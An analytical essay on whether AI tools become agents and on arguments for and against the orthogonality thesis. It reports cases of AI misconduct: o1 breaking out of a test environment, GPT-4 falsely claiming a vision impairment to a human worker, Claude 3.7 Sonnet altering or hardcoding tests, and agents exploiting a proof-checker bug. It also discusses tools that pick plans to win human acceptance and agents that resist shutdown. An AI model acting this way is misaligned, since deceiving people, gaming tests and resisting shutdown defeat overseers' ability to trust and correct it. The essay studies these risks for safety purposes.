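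Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also rejects the picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its goals, and instead describes a growing range of AI services in which agency is optional. *Comprehensive AI Services*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, quotes Drexler's view that agents are one class of product and not "a natural or necessary engine of progress". If Drexler is right, a society could get the benefits of superintelligence without building superintelligent agents.

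Someone could still order an agent as one of the services. Drexler later wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily in such a world, and perhaps unavoidably. One reader objected that even if services met all the needs of the productive economy, people might still want agents, because an agent that could earn money with little supervision would be enormously valuable to its owner.

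### Plans that include the planner

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its owner has. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than any of the others. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan will be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which could create an agent as a side effect of something complicated, or arrange for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

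A commenter replied that tools are passive, arguing that Google Maps never answers a request for directions to Tunbridge Wells with a route to Timbuktu, and that a tool told to do something and stop should stop. The response was that even if a tool suggests a plan and stops, the plan can still turn the tool into an agent. But Google Maps can't suggest such a plan, because it searches only for routes. Armstrong's argument requires a tool that searches over plans of every kind, including plans for using the tool itself.

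A more serious objection is that a system looking for ways to get itself converted into an agent must already be one. This depends on what the search scores. Suppose a food bank asks a planning tool how to deliver more parcels each week.

| Plan | Extra parcels if carried out | Chance that staff accept it | Expected extra parcels if displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire two more drivers | 700 | 90% | 630 |
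| Let the software direct the vans | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| Give drivers an app with hourly instructions | 880 | 90% | 792 |

If the tool scores each plan as though people had carried it out, it recommends letting the software direct the vans. This would turn the tool into an agent, but the staff can see that and refuse. If the tool scores what will happen after it displays a plan, it recommends the app. The app gives the software almost as much control, and the staff are much more likely to accept it.

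The objection is right about the tool that recommends the app, because that tool selects its words for their effects. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about oracles that interact with a lasting world, which they describe as agents whose actions consist of text. But the objection doesn't apply to the tool that recommends directing the vans, which can suggest being made into an agent without selecting its words to win agreement. Such a suggestion is less alarming, though it could still persuade people who were already considering an agent.

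Armstrong's conclusion that a tool "without a hint of agency" would be motivated to make people convert it into an agent therefore has little support. A commenter defending the argument grants that it is certainly true in a toy setup and that the real question is how far it generalizes. A builder can also block the simplest cases by limiting the plans that the tool searches, but this makes the tool less general.

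### Training on long tasks

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that being able to complete long tasks is more or less the same thing as behaving as if one wants something. Large engineering projects keep running into unforeseen obstacles. A system that switched to a new target after each obstacle would rarely finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to its original target.

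Soares uses "wanting" only for this outward pattern and makes no claim about feelings. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, it would start to be useful to talk about its goals. A chess program is a little like this because it steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent does.

Soares also claims, admittedly with even less argument, that the system need not want what its developers trained it to want. Human desires for food and friendship once led people to have many descendants, but people with the same desires later invented birth control. A system that had become very good at overcoming obstacles but had picked up the wrong goal might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

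*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that AIs tend to become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. It gives several examples:

- OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.
- GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have a vision impairment.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its code pass tests by directly returning the expected values, or changed the tests.

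More recent cases involve groups of agents. Genewein and colleagues report that groups given a goal and an automatic evaluator have regularly begun to coordinate and try other approaches when the standard ones failed. In one study they describe, agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. But several agents objected to the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and eventually organized a boycott, also without being asked.

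These cases show that agents may do things nobody requested. They are weaker evidence that tools become agents, because these systems already had tasks to carry out and ways to act. A developer who rewards a model for finishing long tasks also rewards persistence, so the model's persistence is less surprising than the actions it persists in, such as editing a test when it was supposed to fix the program.

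Soares's argument also applies to a whole system and doesn't require any single part to want something. A wrapper that observes, replans and acts again will return to its target after every setback, even if the predictor inside would serve the opposite objective equally well. The system then wants something in Soares's sense, but only while the loop runs. But if developers train the predictor itself on long tasks, the predictor may become persistent, in which case changing the wrapper's objective won't remove the persistence.

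In the trading simulations that Arike, Menon and their colleagues ran, newer and more capable models kept to their stated goal better than older ones, which fits part of Soares's argument. But that goal came from the prompt, so the result doesn't support the claim that trained systems end up pursuing something else. The cheating on tests supports that claim somewhat better, since those models pursued a passing result instead of what users wanted.

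### The agent products of 2026

By late 2026, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX all offered personal agents to the public. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), published on September 8, describes Muse as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

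Regular use was lower. Some weeks after the launch, internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. The difference suggests that many people used the agent in weeks when they gave it no instructions.

OpenAI announced its own agents, called Dots, on September 29. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the steps that led to them. ChatGPT began as a place to get answers, the later ChatGPT Work took on long jobs across apps and files, and Dots keep working after the user closes the chat. Each Dot runs on its own cloud computer, where it can browse the web, and connects to over 4,000 apps through plugins.

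A chatbot becomes a Dot largely through the equipment around the model. In November, OpenAI began sending some of the Dots' tasks to a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*. A product that can change its model from task to task partly resembles the construction, in which the wrapper and the predictor are separate parts. But developers have trained such models to be useful assistants, so they are not goal-neutral predictors.

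Companies have a clear reason to sell agents. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Forlini reports that Muse's success convinced the industry that personal agents were the next step.

Cost has been the main obstacle. SpaceX's Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users by early November (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*), but Elon Musk called the cost of running it "unsustainably high relative to revenue". OpenAI at first offered Dots to individuals only with a $100-a-month subscription. On December 2, after making its models cheaper to run, it opened them to subscribers paying $20. The company estimates that one newer model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight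 with Meta Muse*).

This record strongly supports the claim that people will turn tools into agents because agents are useful. Several companies built agents within months of each other, millions of people signed up, and the price fell quickly. The record provides little evidence about whether agents think better, because the companies were selling convenience. It gives no support to the idea that tools recommend their own conversion, since the reported motives are commercial. It also doesn't show agency emerging without anyone intending it, because the companies set out to build agents.

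Genewein and colleagues reach a similar position. They accept that a system could in theory be highly intelligent without being an agent, and mention oracles and the Scientist AI as examples. But they expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents, because human feedback is slow and expensive in both training and supervision. Their forecast doesn't require agents to be more intelligent.

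### Where people still take the last step

Most everyday questions, such as when a museum opens, leave little for an agent to do. Forlini reports that ChatGPT's voice mode had 250 million weekly users in November. OpenAI put the number of searches on ChatGPT at a fifth of Google's. Muse had only a few million weekly users, though it was new and available in few countries. For now, answering questions appears to be a much larger business than acting for people.

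Dots are a feature of ChatGPT, so a person can use the same service as a tool for getting answers and as an agent. According to Keverenge, a Dot asks for approval before sensitive actions. It acts as an agent when it monitors a project and more like a tool when it proposes something risky. A company can therefore turn a tool into an agent one kind of action at a time. A commenter on Armstrong's essay asked how to prevent people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea.

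People also keep control of the final step where mistakes are serious or someone must be held responsible for them. Pilots still oversee autopilots. People may use a model to find promising drugs, but doctors run the trials and decide which patients get them. Gwern grants that the adoption of agents could be slowed or stopped by regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together, as might happen if an enemy hacked a fleet of drones. But Gwern expects the pressure to adopt agents to remain. The lender's figures suggest that this pressure will be weakest where a single error is very expensive and where a reviewer can still catch one.

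The final step can also become a formality. Gwern describes drivers who lose their own skill by following GPS directions, and sees signs that operational pressure is leading the people who oversee military drones to approve decisions without scrutiny. Google Maps only recommends routes, but so many drivers follow them that it can change a city's traffic. An observer could test whether such a product is still a tool in practice by measuring how often people reject its recommendations, and whether they reject bad ones more often than good ones.

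## What the construction shows about the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis covers agents with far greater capabilities and far stranger goals than the personal agents that run errands for their owners in 2026. In one of his main arguments for the thesis, Armstrong builds such an agent by attaching an oracle to an ordinary AI.

### An oracle and a questioner

In a part of *General Purpose Intelligence* headed "Oracles show the way", Armstrong argues as follows, with G standing for any goal:

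- People could build an oracle, here meaning a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would follow from a given decision.
- People could build a human-level AI with goal G.
- That AI could ask the oracle about the results of different actions and take the one that best accomplishes G.
- The two together would be a superintelligent agent with goal G.

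Suppose the goal G is to count as many grains of sand on Boracay as possible. The human-level AI (the questioner) then acts as the wrapper, scoring each plan by how many grains the oracle forecasts would be counted. The AI's own forecasts may be no better than a person's, but it uses the oracle's instead.

Armstrong stresses that the argument also runs in reverse, so if nobody could build a superintelligent sand counter, nobody could build the oracle either, as long as the other steps hold. He finds it hard to believe that the oracle is impossible, because any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions to choose among them. Someone who denies the thesis must hold that AIs can have this general skill only if they have certain goals, and would lose it if their goals changed. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment on Armstrong's short post *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable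 superintelligence* (2012) that if the thesis is false, it is "mysteriously impossible" to build a system that generates actions, predicts their consequences and selects among them by any criterion except one.

Armstrong argues separately that a human-level AI could have almost any goal. People have had extremely varied goals, and he assumes that an AI could share any of them. For other goals, he suggests combining an AI that values its own survival with a simple program that measures the AI's progress toward a goal G and punishes or erases it if it makes none. He compares this to a job, in which people work hard for ends they don't share. The program has to be able to measure progress toward G, so this approach doesn't help with goals that are hard to state.

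Armstrong's restricted thesis excludes cripplingly complex goals and goals about the agent's own intelligence, and the same exclusions apply to this construction. But he allows impossible goals, so an agent could want to disprove a basic rule of logic, though it would fail.

He also distinguishes two ways in which the thesis could be false of the superintelligences that people design. They might all end up with one of a few goals ("convergence"), or large categories of goals might be impossible for them to have while many others remained possible ("incompleteness"). Against convergence, he points out that designers would try to stop their AI from drifting away from the designers' own goals, and that convergence would require every such attempt to fail. He considers this reasoning weaker against incompleteness. The oracle argument works equally well against both, because the same oracle could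 advise every questioner.

### What the oracle has to be like

An oracle that answers accurately however people plan to use the answers seems to be an example of what is in dispute, a superintelligence that isn't moral. Someone who believes that every superintelligence is moral would expect the oracle to refuse to help the sand counter, or to mislead it, if the counting would hurt people. XiXiDu, a commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post, called the post's reasoning tautological. If superintelligence includes acting morally, then nobody can make a superintelligence immoral without making it less intelligent, just as nobody can make an oracle give wrong answers without it ceasing to be an oracle.

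But the premise is much narrower than the conclusion. It requires only a superintelligence that gives accurate answers, and the argument derives agents for almost every goal from that. The oracle could even have a goal of its own, as long as that goal was to answer accurately and the oracle didn't pursue it by influencing events. This is hard to guarantee, because a forecast can make itself come true. Many people who doubt that a superintelligence would count sand would accept a superhuman weather forecaster. If they also accepted one that forecasts the results of decisions, they would be committed to accepting that agents for almost every goal are possible, including one that counts sand.

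Armstrong also describes a way to get a moral AI to work toward G. Suppose it would do so for a day in exchange for something it considers very good. Its owner runs it for a day, turns it off without keeping the bargain, and starts a fresh copy the next morning. The AI's behavior during the day depends only on its program and its inputs, so breaking the promise afterward can't change that behavior. Armstrong admits that such tricks may not work with every design. A superintelligence would also have good reason to suspect this one.

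### Knowing what to ask

The questioner and the oracle together can choose only among actions that the questioner thinks of. Armstrong's standard for a superhuman AI includes writing the most successful novels. If a mediocre novelist writes 1,000 drafts and the oracle forecasts the sales of each, the best draft may still be mediocre.

The novelist would do much better by consulting the oracle while writing the book. For each paragraph, the novelist writes ten versions and asks how many copies the finished book would sell with each one, assuming the novelist writes the rest the same way. A novel of 2,000 paragraphs takes 20,000 forecasts, and this method produces the best-selling of 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible novels. To make these forecasts, though, the oracle has to work out which paragraphs the novelist will choose later, so it does nearly all of the search.

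The argument therefore requires an oracle that can both find good plans and predict the results of plans that others propose. Armstrong seems to accept this, since he says opponents must deny that anyone could build "general purpose planners" as well as oracles.

Understanding the answers is easier. The sand counter compares only the numbers of grains, so it doesn't need to know why a counting machine works, and it can ask for instructions simple enough to follow. But the oracle and the questioner must mean the same thing by "counted", or the pair will pursue something other than G.

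### Whose goal it is

In this pair, the goal of counting sand belongs only to the component that is no more intelligent than a person, not to the superintelligent one. A skeptic could therefore object that the argument hasn't produced a superintelligence with goal G.

Armstrong would answer from his informal definition of a goal, which says that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. He is willing to count committees and corporations as agents. If a storm destroyed the counting machines or the government closed the beach, the pair would find another way to count the sand, and would do so better than any person could. Neither part could do this alone, so it makes sense to attribute the goal to the pair. Similarly, a company can build airliners even if none of its employees could do so alone.

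The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, which brings a room to the same temperature from many starting points. It is the right definition for predicting what a powerful system will do, though it won't satisfy a philosopher who thinks a goal must be something the agent understands and endorses.

*The Obliqueness Thesis*, by Jessica Taylor, denies that agents tend to separate into a part that holds values and a part that holds beliefs. The oracle and the questioner are separate because someone built them that way, so the construction shows that such agents are possible but not that they are typical. In an AI trained as a single network, values and beliefs may be so entangled that changing one also changes the other.

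### Whether the pair would keep its goal

If the questioner can rewrite its own program, it can change its goal. Yudkowsky compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse because he can foresee the murders and doesn't want them to happen. Similarly, the sand counter would ask the oracle how many grains it would count if it adopted a different goal. The answer would usually be fewer, so it would keep its current goal.

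There are exceptions, in which an agent's current goal gives it a reason to change that goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximizer captured by a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the captor's goal. In return, it offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as large as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximizer agrees because this leads to more paperclips than refusing would. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals to win the trust of potential partners, or drop part of a goal if storing that part would use more resources than it is likely to justify.

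These arguments assume that an agent judges a new goal by its current one. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that strange minds can exist but rejects the assumption that a "dumb target" will stay stable when a mind reflects on it without limit. Häggström concedes that his own defense of the paperclip maximizer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

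The builder of an oracle and questioner can avoid much of this problem by locking the questioner's code. The builder can still make the pair more capable by replacing the oracle with a better one, because this doesn't change the questioner, which holds G.

A commenter on an early draft of Armstrong's paper suggested that beyond some level, an AI may need philosophical ability to improve itself, and that this ability may lead every AI to one particular goal. If so, there might be a limit to how powerful an agent made by pairing a predictor or oracle with an arbitrary goal could become. Armstrong asked in reply why anyone would find this claim more convincing than the same claim about mathematical ability.

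The commenter answered that humans can use philosophical reasoning to improve their theories of rational choice and also tend to choose their goals that way, while animals and today's narrow AIs do neither. An agent that couldn't reason like this might be stuck with a flawed decision theory and miss some deals with agents that can predict its choices. The suggestion is hard to rule out, but it is based on a correlation across only a few kinds of mind.

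### Moral truths that the questioner ignores

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a 2023 post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that if moral realism is true, a sufficiently intelligent agent would realize that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. It adds that the agent, if rational, would then pursue pleasure. The post gives the orthogonality thesis roughly a 50% chance of being true.

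The idea that a superintelligence would necessarily be moral has some appeal. Dung (2024) rejects it in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, but grants that a smarter person should generally be better at reasoning and learning, including about morality. Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis.

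The philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference" shows how a preference might be irrational in itself. The man cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday, although he has no false beliefs about either. Bostrom doesn't dispute that this may be irrational, but says the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is all that "intelligence" means in the thesis.

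An oracle makes the realist's objection easier to test. Suppose moral truths exist and the oracle knows all of them. The questioner is considering two plans for counting sand.

| Plan | Forecast: grains counted in a year | Is the plan wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay willing islanders to count | 1 billion | No |
| Force everyone on the island to count | 100 billion | Yes |

The questioner compares the numbers of grains and picks forced labor. It might ask whether the plan is wrong, perhaps to predict protests, but the answer isn't part of the score. The system as a whole therefore does the wrong thing even though it has access to the moral truth.

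Häggström explains that moral truths would make a superintelligence behave well only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them and knowing them compelled it to act on them. The example assumes that the truths exist and that the oracle knows them, but not that this knowledge compels the pair to act on them. Yudkowsky calls the view that moral knowledge must motivate anyone who has it "universalist moral internalism".

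According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's page, philosophers usually use "internalism" for a different claim about what moral words express, namely that people who judge an action to be right must be at least slightly motivated to do it. The oracle could report that forced labor is wrong without making a moral judgment in this sense, just as an atheist can report what a religion forbids. Dung likewise argues that the objection misunderstands what internalism implies.

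A realist could still insist that moral knowledge would affect the oracle itself, so that it refused to help or gave false forecasts. This is consistent, but it means accepting Armstrong's contrapositive, that nobody could build an accurate oracle. In his 2012 post, Armstrong also argues that if every superintelligence inevitably becomes moral, its creators can't prevent this, so they can't control it. The commenter JGWeissman expected realists to accept that conclusion and approve of whatever the superintelligence did.

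### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine how the thesis contributes to the case that AI might cause human extinction. They reconstruct that case as follows:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

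Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, a greater version of what humans have, including the ability to reflect on and revise goals. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

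Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. Those who warn about AI expect such a program to reason about more than the board and realize that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no principled basis for expecting the first realization but ruling out the second.

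Häggström replies that the program could consider both thoughts. If "important" means "helpful for winning at Go", it would correctly reject the second. If the word refers to an outside standard, such as the Ten Commandments or total suffering, the program might agree that other things are more important and keep playing, because its only goal is to win.

A fact affects the choices of the oracle and questioner only if it changes how many grains of sand they expect to count. Being turned off would reduce the count, so the questioner has a reason to ask about it. The oracle may also be able to assess the goal of counting sand better than any philosopher, but a low assessment wouldn't change its forecast for any plan. So the pair can have very broad intelligence, including about ethics, and still use all of it for a fixed end. Müller and Cannon doubt that any notion of intelligence is both general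 enough to threaten humanity and instrumental enough to exclude ethical reflection on goals. The construction requires only the weaker condition that such reflection doesn't determine what the pair does.

They do consider an AI that has moral insight but no motivation to act on it. They accept that this is possible, but say that it would need substantial argument of its own. Armstrong's construction provides one, so the disagreement turns again on whether anyone could build the oracle. (Müller and Cannon don't conclude that AI is harmless. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.)

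### From possible agents to likely ones

The oracle doesn't have to be practical if the aim is only to show that agents with almost any goal can exist. Armstrong imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that calculates the future from the laws of physics and advises an obedient agent inside it. This pair could pursue any measurable goal. He then imagines asking an equally idealized agent to design an AI that could run in our world and would serve the agent's goal. Opponents of the thesis have to say that even this designer would fail for some goals. The argument supports the weak form of orthogonality well, but it doesn't show how efficient the resulting AI would be.

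The strong form adds that the agent needn't be inefficient or complicated. In Yudkowsky's illustration, aliens offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many, so an agent that simply wants paperclips shouldn't either. The oracle construction supports this as far as forecasting goes, because a forecast takes the same computation whether the questioner wants the paperclips or the fortune. But Yudkowsky says the strong form would be false if agents with some goals had special difficulty keeping them, and an oracle's forecasts alone don't rule that out.

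Yudkowsky was about 99% confident in the thesis. In the comments, Paul Christiano called that confidence far too high, even for a version of the thesis that lets the agent be only half as efficient as its rivals. He worried, among other things, that a powerful agent might contain many processes that tend to spread for their own sake. Keeping them in check would take constant effort, and an agent with simpler values might need less of it.

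Christiano also estimated the effect of a small handicap. He considered two projects racing to take over the world, with each project's productivity varying by about a factor of two through luck. If one is 5% less efficient, it has about a 48% chance of being the more productive, which he called "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that separating values from knowledge would cripple any intelligence. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, far too many to score. Language models avoid this problem by generating plausible continuations directly. They learn what is plausible from human writing, which also reflects human values, so Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

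A practical wrapper also avoids scoring every option, because it can apply its objective to a model's proposals alone. Still, Heylighen's argument gives some reason to think that if a model proposes the kinds of plan people usually want, the wrapper will have to search harder for plans that suit strange goals. That counts against the strong form of the thesis for agents built on language models. Heylighen also says there is no chance that a language model asked to maximize paperclips would suggest making them out of people, except perhaps because its training data included Bostrom's thought experiment. That is a large exception, because models do pick up ideas from stories about AI.

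People might not be able to build the oracle soon enough for it to matter. Wei Dai, another commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post, suggested that the only practical ways to create a superintelligence might be to evolve one or to copy the smartest people into software and let the copies improve themselves, and that these methods might severely limit the goals it could have. General-purpose oracles might be unable to compete with humans until a superintelligence already existed. Armstrong's pair would then be possible in principle, but the first superintelligences would have been created in other ways and might decide whether anyone else got an oracle.

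General-purpose text predictors have arrived without a superintelligence to build them, and people already use them for many purposes. This makes Wei Dai's scenario less likely but doesn't rule it out, because Armstrong's oracle must be far better than people at forecasting the results of decisions. Heylighen contrasts AI's impressive results in mathematics with early evidence that AI agents still do significantly worse than humans on open-ended research questions.

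Dangerous agents can be possible without being likely, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats what most agents would tend to do as a separate claim from what agents could do. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that showing such agents are possible can seem to support much stronger conclusions, partly because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

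In his early draft, Armstrong expected the thesis to narrow as people learned how developers would build AI and what those developers would want from it. Until then, he thought people should assume that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. He predicted that by the eve of the first AIs, the thesis would "likely have pretty much collapsed", because the most likely outcomes would be the goals the designers wanted or specific, identifiable mistakes.
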